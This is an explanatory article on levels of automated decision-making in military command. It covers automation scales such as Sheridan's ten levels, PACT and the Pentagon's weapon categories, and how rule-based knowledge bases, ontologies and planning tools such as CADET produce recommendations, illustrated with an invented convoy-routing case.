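# Levels of automated decision-making in military command, and the knowledge bases behind them

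## How military decisions are made and where machines enter

Automated decision-making in military command is the use of machines to make, or help make, military decisions. Some systems do a small part of the work, such as sorting incoming reports for an intelligence officer. Others propose a plan or an action for a person to accept, amend or refuse. The most automated systems select an action and carry it out without human approval.

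The idea of using computers to support military command is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). An essay in E-International Relations (2022) traces the US Defense Department's interest in automated data processing for command back to at least the 1960s. It also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, a decade-long programme begun in the 1980s to build software that would help commanders make sense of a battle. In July 2026 the US Army took an experimental planning program, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California. The aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

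### Command, control and the commander's intent

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. The manual is part of the Army's doctrine, its official teaching on how to operate. Command always belongs to an individual, not a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces in line with what the commander intends. The headquarters sends out directions, receives reports, and adjusts. The Army regards control as mostly science, because factors such as movement rates and fuel consumption can be measured. It regards command as mostly art, dependent on "actions only human beings can perform". Machines fit most easily into the measurable part. An advocate of machine planning would contest the claim that only human beings can perform the actions command requires.

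The chain of command is the line of commanders through which orders pass down and reports pass up, with each commander answering to the one above. A commander can give a subordinate the authority to decide in some area, and the subordinate then answers to the commander for how they use it. The commander remains responsible for whatever the unit does or fails to do. The Army also expects commanders to identify the decisions they must make themselves. These are reserved decisions, which law, policy or an order keeps for a named person.

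Armies have long had to decide how much to delegate. Most Western armies use mission command, in which the superior states the result and the subordinate chooses the means. The approach grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, when reformers saw that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. It relies mainly on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants at its end. The US Army limits this statement to a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it and act on it when the plan no longer fits. One example in the Army's manual is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864. Grant named the army he wanted Sherman to break up and left him "free to execute it" in his own way.

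Armies had to decide how much to delegate long before machines could make decisions, and commanders delegate more in some operations than in others. The landing phase of an air assault needs precise timing and tight control, while a pursuit leaves many decisions to the officers in front. The U.S. Army's list of considerations includes the time available, the risk, the subordinate's training, the trust between commander and subordinate, and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is.

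Better communications can strengthen this arrangement or weaken it. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that once every level sees the same live picture, a distant headquarters may start to direct small units itself, turning the commander from a coach into a chess player. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is more hopeful, suggesting that armies with a long habit of delegation may be well placed to use AI to empower junior leaders. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* presents the machine's ability to condense data as a support for mission command. The disagreement is largely about what senior officers will do with a better view, which the technology does not determine.

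### From a task to an order

In all but the smallest units, commanders decide with the help of a staff, which gathers information, works out options and writes the orders. The US Army's formal procedure is the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists its seven steps: receipt of mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, or candidate plans; and the production of orders.

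Suppose a brigade receives an order to hold a bridge while another force crosses. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes what comes next. The staff collects maps, the higher headquarters' order and its own running assessments. The commander determines how much time is available and whether to shorten the process, and the brigade sends subordinate units a first warning order so they can start to prepare.

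In mission analysis, which the handbook divides into 18 parts, the staff then works out what the problem is. They separate the tasks the order specifies from those it only implies (holding the bridge may imply keeping a road open behind it). They study the enemy, the ground, the weather and the civilian population. They record constraints, sort facts from assumptions, and list the information the commander will need most. The commander makes a separate analysis at the same time to compare with the staff's. The staff also writes down its criteria for judging plans before anyone drafts one.

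The staff then develops several courses of action. It plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, a technique called war-gaming, and compares the results against the criteria. The commander approves one, perhaps with changes, and the staff turns it into an order.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that, in practice, units short of time often leave out steps, which tends to make the result worse, and that early mistakes cause more trouble the longer planning goes on. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) draws on several exercises in which staffs often failed to supply the information their commanders needed. A more recent handbook, the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, has the stated aim of reversing bad trends at the training centres. These are trainers' observations, not measured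 error rates, but they matter when comparing a machine-assisted staff with the alternative, a tired human staff.

Many decisions do not go through all seven steps. The U.S. Army distinguishes analytic decisions, made by comparing several options, from intuitive ones, in which an experienced commander recognises a pattern and chooses an acceptable course of action without looking for the best. Intuition is faster and suits combat, but it can mislead a commander whose experience comes from a different kind of war. In practice, commanders mix the two.

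### Why software shapes a decision before anyone decides

The E-International Relations essay states that "decisions are process outputs" and compares a decision to a dish. Changing an ingredient changes what the diner gets, however freely he or she then chooses to eat it. Debates that ask only whether a person gave the final order miss how earlier steps shaped the decision.

A program might score two plans for the bridge out of ten on speed and on the safety of the troops. Plan A gets 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and plan B gets 5 and 7. With equal weights, A wins by 13 to 12. If safety counts double, B wins by 19 to 17, though nothing about the enemy or the river has changed. A commander who sees only the ranking has accepted somebody's judgment of how to weigh casualties against time, and may not know who made it.

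Filtering comes earlier and leaves fewer traces. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, social media and other sources. Palantir says it can automatically alert users when conditions they have defined are met. An event that meets none of those conditions triggers no such alert, and commanders can hardly weigh a development that nobody has brought to their attention.

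Some decisions are largely made in advance. Planners mark decision points, the times and places at which they expect the commander to have to choose, and list the possible responses in a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet that pairs events with actions. During the operation, often all that remains is to determine whether the event has occurred. If software fuses the sensor reports and indicates that it has, the commander still gives the order, but the software's output largely determines the decision.

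Human staffs also filter and rank information, and commanders have always depended on them. The essay's argument is conceptual and does not show how much software changes outcomes compared with a staff officer's habits. Still, one program installed in many headquarters can repeat the same omission in all of them, whereas two majors will leave out different things. A commander can also ask a major why a report went unmentioned, but the program may offer no explanation that an officer can test.

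### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation means a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose how to act, without step-by-step instructions, in circumstances its operators did not specify in advance. An alarm on a timer is automated but has almost no autonomy, while a drone that finds its own way round an unexpected obstacle has some. The difference is one of degree, and writers draw the line in different places.

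AI is a way of building such machines. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, learns from data, and improves its own behaviour. Read strictly, this excludes programs that only follow hand-written rules, which computer scientists have long counted as AI. Those programs matter in command because early decision support systems, in use since the 1970s, relied on elaborate decision trees to which developers gradually added knowledge of the field. Machine learning has since shifted much of the work from writing rules to training on examples.

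A knowledge base is the store of facts, rules, doctrine and relations from which an AI system draws conclusions. For the bridge, it might hold each vehicle's weight, the load the span can bear, and a rule that no vehicle may cross if the total exceeds the limit. The U.S. Army separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down and transfer, from tacit knowledge, the feel for nuance that comes with experience. It assigns tacit knowledge to "individuals, not technology". A traditional knowledge base holds only explicit knowledge. Systems that learn from examples blur this distinction because they can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

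A decision support system provides information or recommendations to a person who is meant to decide, whereas a weapon system applies force. The distinction depends on the system's output, so a program that nominates targets counts as decision support even when its list leads to an air strike. Public debate has focused on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, partly because campaigners have used the image of the killer robot. Planning and intelligence software gets less attention, although it affects many more decisions than whether to fire.

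What most separates one arrangement from another is the effect of a person's silence.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs or recommends | Decides and gives the order | No order goes out |
| Approval mode ("human in the loop") | Proposes a specific action and stands ready to carry it out | Agrees or refuses | Nothing happens |
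| Veto mode ("human on the loop") | Announces or begins an action | Watches, and can stop it in time | The action goes ahead |
| Operation without human involvement | Selects and carries out the action | Set the limits earlier; has no part in this decision | The action goes ahead |

The numbered scales of automation divide this range more finely. Veto mode already has a human precedent in mission command, where subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. The English labels are less dependable than the table suggests. For example, Simonetti and Tripodi expect the decision phase to keep needing a human "on the loop", but they want that person to exercise judgement and draw on professional experience, which goes beyond having a chance to object.

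### More data, less time and someone to answer

Commanders used to lack information. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, satellites, drones and other sensors now produce far more than people can turn into something usable. The time available to do so is also shrinking. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a paper written largely by US Army researchers, call the present planning process linear and slow. They expect future staffs to complete it in ever shorter periods, with jammed or broken communications. They propose software that generates, analyses and compares courses of action simultaneously and keeps revising them as the battle develops. People would correct the plans and make the final selection.

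The proposal is a vision illustrated with invented soldiers' accounts, and it reports no field results. Parts of the supporting technology are nevertheless on their way to units. In *Army leaders* (2026), the U.S. Army says it is ready to extend its Next Generation Command and Control system across the force, with shared data and AI applications at every level from the single soldier to the corps, a formation of several divisions. If such a tool produces a plan in seconds and a staff needs an hour to check it, checking becomes the slowest part of the process and the part a commander in a hurry is most tempted to shorten.

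The need for speed conflicts with the demand that somebody answer for the result. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* acknowledges that people make mistakes and break laws, and that the public may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a human's. It still supports the demand, arguing that accountability protects people from arbitrary state power and that a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot.

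Existing doctrine specifies who is accountable for a delegated decision, but it is based on the assumption that authority is delegated to people. When a colonel delegates a decision to a captain, the captain answers to the colonel for how he or she used the authority, and the colonel answers for the outcome. If the colonel delegates the decision to software, no subordinate answers for how the authority was used. The colonel must still answer for the outcome, but may have had no time to examine the software's judgement.

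## The scales that divide human from machine decisions

Since the 1970s, engineers have been writing scales of automation that specify which parts of a decision a person has handed over to software. Armed forces have borrowed some of these scales and written others themselves.

An invented case helps show how the scales work. A brigade headquarters has to get ammunition and water to a forward battalion before dawn, and the convoy can take one of three routes. The main road is fastest, but enemy drones have flown over it twice this evening. The valley road takes 40 minutes longer and has tree cover most of the way. A farm track stays well clear of the enemy but crosses a small bridge. The commander has delegated the choice to the operations officer, a major. The headquarters also has a planning program, which receives reports from drones and patrols and uses a knowledge base of roads, bridges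 and vehicle weights.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels run from a person working unaided to a computer that ignores the person. Sheridan restated the list in 1992, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence command, reproduces that later version. The right-hand column applies it to the convoy.

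| Level | What the computer does | In the resupply case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The major and the staff work out a route from maps and reports |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of actions | The program lists all three routes |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It removes the farm track, because the bridge cannot bear loaded trucks |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the valley road, and the major may choose another |
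| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | It has the order ready and sends it when the major agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the order after five minutes unless the major stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It sends the order and reports the route to the major |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | It sends the order, and the major has to ask which route the convoy took |
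| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own criteria call for it | It sends the order and alerts the major only if the risk score is above some threshold |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the operator | It sends the order, and the major cannot recall it |

Levels 2 to 4 are forms of decision support, level 5 is approval mode and level 6 is veto mode. From level 7 up, the major has no part in this decision. If the major is busy on the radio when the proposal appears, the convoy stays put at level 5 but starts moving at level 6, so the step between these levels is the most important on the scale for responsibility.

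The steps measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 describe how much of the choosing the computer does, levels 5 and 6 describe whose consent the action needs, and the higher levels mostly describe what the operator is told afterwards. The numbers therefore rank the levels without showing how far apart they are. A level 8 system is not twice as automated as a level 4 system, and moving from 8 to 9 makes no difference to the drivers.

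Designers had usually assigned each task entirely to either a person or a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) links the interest in intermediate levels of automation to the hope that operators who stay involved will stay more aware of the situation. Hawley and colleagues repeat Sheridan's complaint that laypeople still think of automation as all or nothing, although few systems leave the operator with no function.

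### A separate level for each stage

The ten levels are mostly about choosing an action, but much of the work comes before that choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The paper's ten-level table covers only "decision and action selection", according to the title it is given in *Automation in Aviation*, a review by the US research organisation MITRE.

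Examples from air traffic control show why the stages need separate treatment. Save (2014) points out that a remote control tower extends what a person can monitor, while an aircraft's automatic brakes replace a human action. Software that predicts whether two aircraft will come too close supports analysis, but finding the best way to keep them apart is a different task and may need a different kind of automation.

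Described in this way, the brigade's program has a profile of four numbers.

| Decision stage | What the program does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects reports and discards old or duplicate ones | Can ask for a list of the discarded reports | 8 |
| Analysing it | Estimates the risk and travel time of each route, and always displays the result | Read the estimates | 7 |
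| Selecting an action | Recommends one route | The major chooses | 4 |
| Carrying it out | Nothing | The staff write and send the order, and soldiers drive the trucks | 1 |

The profile 8-7-4-1 looks more exact than it is. Only the 4 comes directly from a list about choosing actions. The other numbers apply the list's wording by analogy, and another analyst might score the filtering at 7 or 9. From level 5 upwards, the original list also combines choosing an action with carrying it out, so here the selection number describes who chooses the route, and the last number describes who sends the order and moves the trucks.

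Even so, an outsider would learn more from the profile than from "level 4". The major is free to reject the valley road. But suppose that at nine o'clock a patrol reported fresh digging there, a possible sign of mines, and the program discarded the message as a duplicate of one from the afternoon. The major could find this out by asking for the discarded reports, but has no particular reason to ask. The 8 at the start of the profile gives an outsider a reason to check the filtering.

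### PACT and the pilot's contract

Ten levels at each of four stages make 10,000 possible profiles, far too many for a pilot to manage under fire. British researchers building an assistant for fast-jet pilots wanted a scale that was easy to understand and to change in flight, so they cut the levels to six in a scale called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson), a 2002 NATO symposium paper, describes the use of PACT in the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project.

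The assistant applies stored tactical and operational knowledge to the state of the aircraft and the threats around it, and recommends actions. A separate module uses signals such as brain activity, heart rate and gaze direction to estimate how well the pilot is coping. A task manager compares the output of both with the mission plan and divides the work between pilot and machine. The project followed earlier proposals for a "safety net" that would temporarily take over from a pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented. Pilots were wary of that idea, and the need to override their authority "proved hard to sell".

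PACT leaves the authority with the pilot:

- At level 0, Commanded, the pilot does the task without help.
- At level 1, At Call, the computer gives advice only on request.
- At level 2, Advisory, it gives advice unprompted.
- At level 3, In Support, it also acts if the pilot authorises the action.
- At level 4, Direct Support, it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
- At level 5, Automatic, it acts by itself, while the pilot monitors it and can interrupt.

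The middle levels are named after army terms for the support one unit gives another. The designers expected military users to find these terms familiar.

Taylor and colleagues call the arrangement "contractual autonomy". Before take-off the pilot assigns a level to each task and agrees the conditions under which that level may change. In one example, the release of chaff, a cloud of material that confuses enemy radar, starts at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The pilot can look up the reasons for a change on a display and override the change.

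The paper describes an invented mission in which two missile attacks leave the aircraft short of fuel. Evasive manoeuvres are at level 5 during the first attack, but the pilot interrupts the computer and makes a last-ditch turn himself. Choosing a new route is at level 2, so the assistant offers two routes and recommends one, and the pilot asks for more detail before accepting it. The assistant then detects signs that the pilot is under stress and losing track of the aircraft's altitude. Under the agreed rules, it raises the release of flares from level 3 to level 4, but lowers missile avoidance from 3 to 2 because violent turns would burn scarce fuel. A scale with a single setting for the whole aircraft would not have allowed both changes.

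In this proof of concept, a test pilot repeatedly flew the sequence of threats and re-routing, but the paper gives no comparison with pilots who lacked the assistant. The contract matters most when a pilot is partly or wholly incapacitated, and the researchers acknowledged that they still had to collect expert knowledge for those cases.

A brigade could write a similar contract. Route selection might be set to Advisory until the convoy leaves and to In Support afterwards, so that the program can redirect the trucks as soon as the major agrees. One difference is that the pilot who sets the levels is in the aircraft and bears the risk, whereas the major would be setting them for drivers who may never learn what they are.

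### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets out a coarser scale, which applies only to weapons and divides them into semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches it and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop.

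The ten levels, PACT and the Pentagon's categories line up only approximately.

| Arrangement | Ten levels | PACT | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 0 | None |
| Decision support | 2 to 4 | 1 and 2 | None for the software itself |
| Approval mode | 5 | 3 | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto mode | 6 | 4, and 5 if the pilot has time to interrupt | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Operation without human involvement | 7 to 10 | 5 if there is no time to interrupt | Autonomous |

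The Pentagon's categories depend on who selects the target, which can change while a weapon is in the air. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to meet the requirement for a specific target group, so the swarm would count as semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether the operator has still selected them. The Pentagon's directive gives examples of a target group but does not specify how narrowly an operator must define one.

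A weapon's category also depends on the rules for its use. Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can find and track targets by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator has to make the final decision on whether to engage. The same hardware would count as operator-supervised under one set of rules and semi-autonomous under another, so an inspector could not classify the drone without seeing the unit's orders.

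The resupply program has no Pentagon category because it is not a weapon and does not control one. It would still have none if its profile changed from 8-7-4-1 to 10-10-10-10. Just Security notes a similar uncertainty about AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and suggests that the Pentagon address it in the directive review that the White House has ordered.

### What a single number leaves out

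A single number for a whole system can make very different arrangements look alike. The profile 8-7-4-1 averages 5. So does the profile of a second brigade, where the program lists sensors for the staff to choose from (2), suggests a risk estimate that they may reject (4), and sets the route unless someone vetoes it within five minutes (6). Driverless trucks then set off and report their progress only when asked (8). These trucks leave without an order, while in the first brigade nothing moves until the major gives one. Level 5 means approval mode, which neither brigade uses at any stage.

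Engineers do use single numbers, though usually for one function at a time. *Decision allocation of C2 system based on ULMADM*, a paper by Liu, Chen and Kong from a laboratory in Luoyang, China, examines the command-and-control system of a formation of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It uses expert ratings to calculate a level of 4 for the system's target-clustering function. In the paper's table, level 4 means that the computer proposes one solution. The number does not specify who chooses the sensors used for the proposal, or whether the operator can see how the computer formed the clusters.

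Weapons can be divided by function as well as by stage. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person chooses its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun is nearly the reverse. Its motion detectors find targets automatically, but its other functions are not autonomous. Both weapons are partly autonomous, but anyone deciding where to put a human check needs to know which functions are automated.

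Even an accurate level does not measure how well the person does their part. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's argument, made at the international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. Both that operator and one who spends half an hour checking each proposal work at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

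A label such as "level 4" describes how somebody has set a system, so it needs to specify the task and the time. Without these details, numbered levels can suggest that a system stays permanently at one level. Hawley and colleagues draw on Sheridan's distinction between shared control, where the person and the computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, and traded control, where one hands the task to the other. The operator of a Patriot air defence battery trades control to the computer when switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode for an incoming ballistic missile. Missile Minder, an older American system, could recommend which unit should engage which threat, and its operators could also let it generate the commands automatically.

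A computer and a person can both gain from a change, but a scale with people at one end and machines at the other also implies that whatever the computer gains, the person loses. This is often true of who gives the order. But suppose the program lets the major move the convoy's departure by an hour, or close the main road, and see within seconds how each change affects the risk. The program then does more analysis and the major has more control over the plan, yet the program stays at level 4.

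The objection that people and machines depend on each other throughout is harder to answer, because it applies to the four-stage model too. In the brigade, the program's risk estimates depend on where the staff have sent patrols, and the staff send patrols where the program shows gaps. If the major drags the recommended route around a village, the program recalculates and proposes a further change. Sheridan's account allows for one side beginning a task and the other refining it. But after three rounds, nobody could say whether the major or the program selected the route. Splitting the work into stages does not help, since each round goes through analysis and selection again.

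Replying to a commentary by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They find a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what people observe in practice, and agree that the outcome likely depends on more than how the operator processes information. They want researchers to move from artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. Parasuraman and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2000, when they wrote that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The four numbers in their model can record that a machine has taken over a stage, but not what new work this has created for the people around it.

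### Why people who write requirements keep the scales

The practical argument for the scales is that manufacturers need to know what to build and duty officers need to know what they may leave to the machine. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a system meets the requirement "The program shall not send a movement order until an authorised officer has approved it". "Human and machine will work as a team" is of little use to manufacturers or duty officers, because almost any system would satisfy it. Regulators outside the military have also found levels useful. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a table of automation levels in its guidance.

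This argument holds against much of the criticism, because a scale can be a good way to record who may do what even if it is a poor theory of how people behave. But the argument justifies only levels that describe observable behaviour, such as whether the machine waits for approval. It does not support giving a whole system a single score or assuming that a given level guarantees a given quality of human judgement.

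It also requires everyone to use the same wording, which they do not always do. In the version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce, a level 7 computer acts and then necessarily informs the operator. In Liu and colleagues' table, level 7 reads "Implement automatically unless it is necessary to notice man", which seems to mean that the computer acts by itself except when it has to notify someone. The difference may only be a translation error, but two contractors working from different versions could deliver systems that behave differently in the cases that matter most, and both could claim to meet level 7.

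A careful order would therefore use the levels as a checklist and state the result in words. For the convoy, it might allow the program to recommend a route but not send one, and leave the choice to the major, or to the duty captain if the major is absent. It might also require the program to display, unprompted, any discarded report about a recommended route, and to get the agreement of one of the two officers before redirecting trucks that are already moving. The display rule lowers the first number in the profile from 8 to 7 for reports about the recommended route, and would have shown the major the patrol's message about fresh digging.

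## How a knowledge base produces a recommendation

When the brigade's program recommends the valley road, the major has to decide how much to trust the recommendation. That depends partly on how the program produced it. A program can draw a recommendation from a knowledge base by applying written rules, filling out a commander's outline with stored knowledge of how military tasks fit together, or having a language model read documents. These methods produce different kinds of errors, some of which are much easier for a staff to catch than others.

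### Five rules for a convoy

An inference engine is the program that applies the rules in a knowledge base to the facts of a case. For the convoy, the brigade might use five invented rules:

1. If a route crosses a bridge that cannot bear the heaviest vehicle, the route is impassable.
2. If enemy drones have flown over a route at least twice in the past six hours, the enemy is watching it.
3. If the enemy is watching a route and trees cover less than half of it, the route is exposed.
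4. If a route is neither impassable nor exposed, and the convoy can arrive on time, the route is acceptable.
5. If exactly one route is acceptable, recommend it.

The facts come from surveys and reports. A loaded truck weighs 22 tonnes, and the bridge on the farm track can bear 15. Drones flew over the main road at 18:40 and 20:15. Trees cover a tenth of the main road and 70% of the valley road. The convoy can leave at 01:00 and must arrive by 05:00. The trip takes two hours by either the valley road or the farm track.

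When the program runs at 22:00, the engine checks every rule against these facts. If a rule's conditions hold, the engine adds the conclusion to the facts. It repeats this process, called forward chaining, until a pass adds no new facts.

| Step | Rule | What the engine uses | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Truck weighs 22 tonnes, bridge bears 15 | The farm track is impassable |
| 2 | 2 | Drone flights at 18:40 and 20:15 | The enemy is watching the main road |
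| 3 | 3 | The conclusion of step 2, and 10% tree cover | The main road is exposed |
| 4 | 4 | No finding against the valley road, and arrival at 03:00 | The valley road is acceptable |
| 5 | 5 | No other acceptable route | Recommend the valley road |

The engine has to finish with rules 1 to 3 before it tries rule 4, because rule 4 depends on the absence of two findings. If it tried rule 4 first, it would have no finding against any route, and the main road would pass. An engine can also work backwards from a question such as "May the convoy take the main road?" It looks for rules that could settle the question, then for the facts those rules need. This is called backward chaining, and it shows the staff which facts are missing.

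The table is a trace, a readable record of the reasoning. If the major doubts the line about the bridge, he or she can call the engineers, who may have strengthened the bridge last week so that it now bears 30 tonnes. If so, a clerk corrects the number, the engine runs again, and the farm track becomes acceptable. But rule 5 no longer applies when two routes are acceptable, a case its writer did not consider, so the program recommends nothing.

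Rules can also conflict. The brigade might add one rule that treats a route as mined if a patrol reports fresh digging on it, and another that treats a route as free of mines if engineers have cleared it in the past 24 hours. If engineers cleared the valley road at noon and a patrol reported fresh digging there at nine that evening, both rules apply. Designers usually settle such conflicts in advance, for example by ranking the rules or by preferring the more specific rule or the newer fact. If the clearance rule ranks first, the program will recommend the valley road despite the later digging. The major could spot the mistake in the trace, but only if the trace includes the overridden rule.

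A missing fact is harder to spot. In the earlier version of the case, the program discarded the patrol's message as a duplicate, so the engine has no record of the digging. Many engines treat whatever they cannot establish as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. Having no report about mines then has the same effect as having a report that there are none. The trace looks as tidy as before because it lists only what the engine used.

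### Facts that stay in somebody's spreadsheet

In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) regard missing data as a bigger obstacle than software. One of their cases is the supply of ammunition to US Army artillery. Planners have to forecast demand from the planned targets, find out what each unit has left, write an order, and arrange transport. Units report their stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but the reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The study proposes a system that would always have an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to review and send, but the draft would look just as complete if a battery's report were missing or wrong.

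In their example from air operations, a target requires four missiles that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two missiles, and two available pilots. Unless the knowledge base includes their qualifications, somebody has to call the squadron to find out whether the pilots may fly the mission. Squadrons have this information but often treat it as local paperwork.

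The engine's designer has to choose what a blank means. If a blank counts as "not qualified", the software will pass over pilots who could fly, while if it counts as "qualified", the software will assign pilots who may not be qualified. A third setting, "unknown", is safer than either, but it refers each blank to a person, and a knowledge base with many gaps would generate so many questions that the software might save the staff no work.

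Delivery companies solve scheduling problems of this kind every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the armed forces could adapt their methods. The companies have the advantage of keeping current information about vehicles, warehouses and workers in one place. Military data owners are often reluctant to share their data, partly because they reasonably fear that others will misread it. The two systems in the study do not exist yet, so its forecasts of faster planning are extrapolations from targeting software the US military already uses.

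### Ontologies and a Ukrainian design

Rule 1 refers to vehicles. To apply it to a fuel tanker that joins the convoy, the engine needs the facts that a tanker is a vehicle and that vehicles have weights. An ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations that can hold between them, supplies these facts. With an ontology, a rule written once for vehicles also covers the tanker.

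Pashchetnyk, Lytvyn and colleagues, in *The Ontological Decision Support System Composition and Structure Determination for Commanders*, a conference paper of 2021, put an ontology at the centre of a system for Ukraine's land forces. They use a standard definition:

O = ⟨C, R, F⟩

C is a finite set of concepts, and R is a finite set of relations between them. F is a finite set of functions that define how to interpret the concepts and relations, including the constraints on them. For the convoy, C would include truck, bridge and route. R would include "crosses" and "is a kind of". F would include the constraint that no vehicle may cross a bridge that cannot bear its weight. Particular trucks and bridges are instances of the concepts. The constraints, also called axioms, make it possible to check whether new information is consistent or to derive further facts from it.

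Most of the knowledge in the Ukrainian system is about how to plan. The designers wanted Ukrainian headquarters from battalion level up to follow the US Army's seven-step decision-making process, for compatibility with NATO. They divided each step into stages, each stage into tasks, and each task into the actions of the commander and staff. A commander who opens the stage on analysing the mission finds its tasks, with advice on how to do them, tactical examples, electronic forms and references to the governing documents. Other modules handle maps, navigation, messages, stored data and calculations such as how far and fast a unit can march.

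The user thus gets a structured guide with calculators attached, but still makes most of the decisions. This is a modest use of a knowledge base, and mistakes are fairly easy to see because an officer can compare the program's list of tasks with the manual. Pashchetnyk and colleagues built a prototype and suggested using it first to train officers and cadets. They expected automating each step to save time, but reported no test of this.

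Ontologies tend to fail where people use the same word for different things. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) gives an example from an American planning tool. An officer enters two attacks that should start at the same time, but "start" could mean when the unit begins to move, when it enters the area, or when it first engages the enemy. For some units these moments could be hours apart. The developers asked officers what they meant and stored a reference point for each type of task. They expected officers from other armies to mean something different, which is a problem for a tool meant to help allies plan together.

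### CADET and the detailed battle plan

That tool was CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which its developers began work on in 1996 with US Army funding. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it turned a commander's outline into a detailed plan. The input was an electronic version of the sketch and short statement that a staff would normally receive. It typically listed between 5 and 50 units, the main features of the ground, and between 2 and 20 broad activities, including what the enemy would probably do. An ordinary laptop then took about 20 seconds to produce a plan of up to 500 actions, with times, routes, expected losses, and fuel and ammunition use.

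CADET's knowledge base was a hierarchy of military activities. Each type of activity came with procedures for breaking it into smaller ones, choosing a unit, finding a route, and estimating the time and resources it would need. The program picked the most urgent or most tightly constrained activity, broke it into smaller ones, scheduled those, and then picked the next. It added 10 to 20 activities at a time because much larger or smaller steps gave worse plans.

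The program scheduled activities by narrowing their time windows. Suppose engineers must begin checking a road between 30 minutes and two hours before a convoy leaves, and the convoy may leave between 01:00 and 02:00. The check can then begin between 23:00 and 01:30. If the engineers are busy until midnight, the window shrinks to between midnight and 01:30. The program passed each change on to every dependent activity.

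For certain actions, CADET's knowledge base also held a likely enemy reaction and a friendly response to it. When one unit had to pass through another's lines, for example, the program assumed that enemy artillery in range would fire on them and set aside guns to fire back. It planned no further moves in the exchange, because they added detail without helping the user. Unlike a chess program, CADET did not compare alternative moves at each point. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent enemy might avoid the predicted reaction, and that a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

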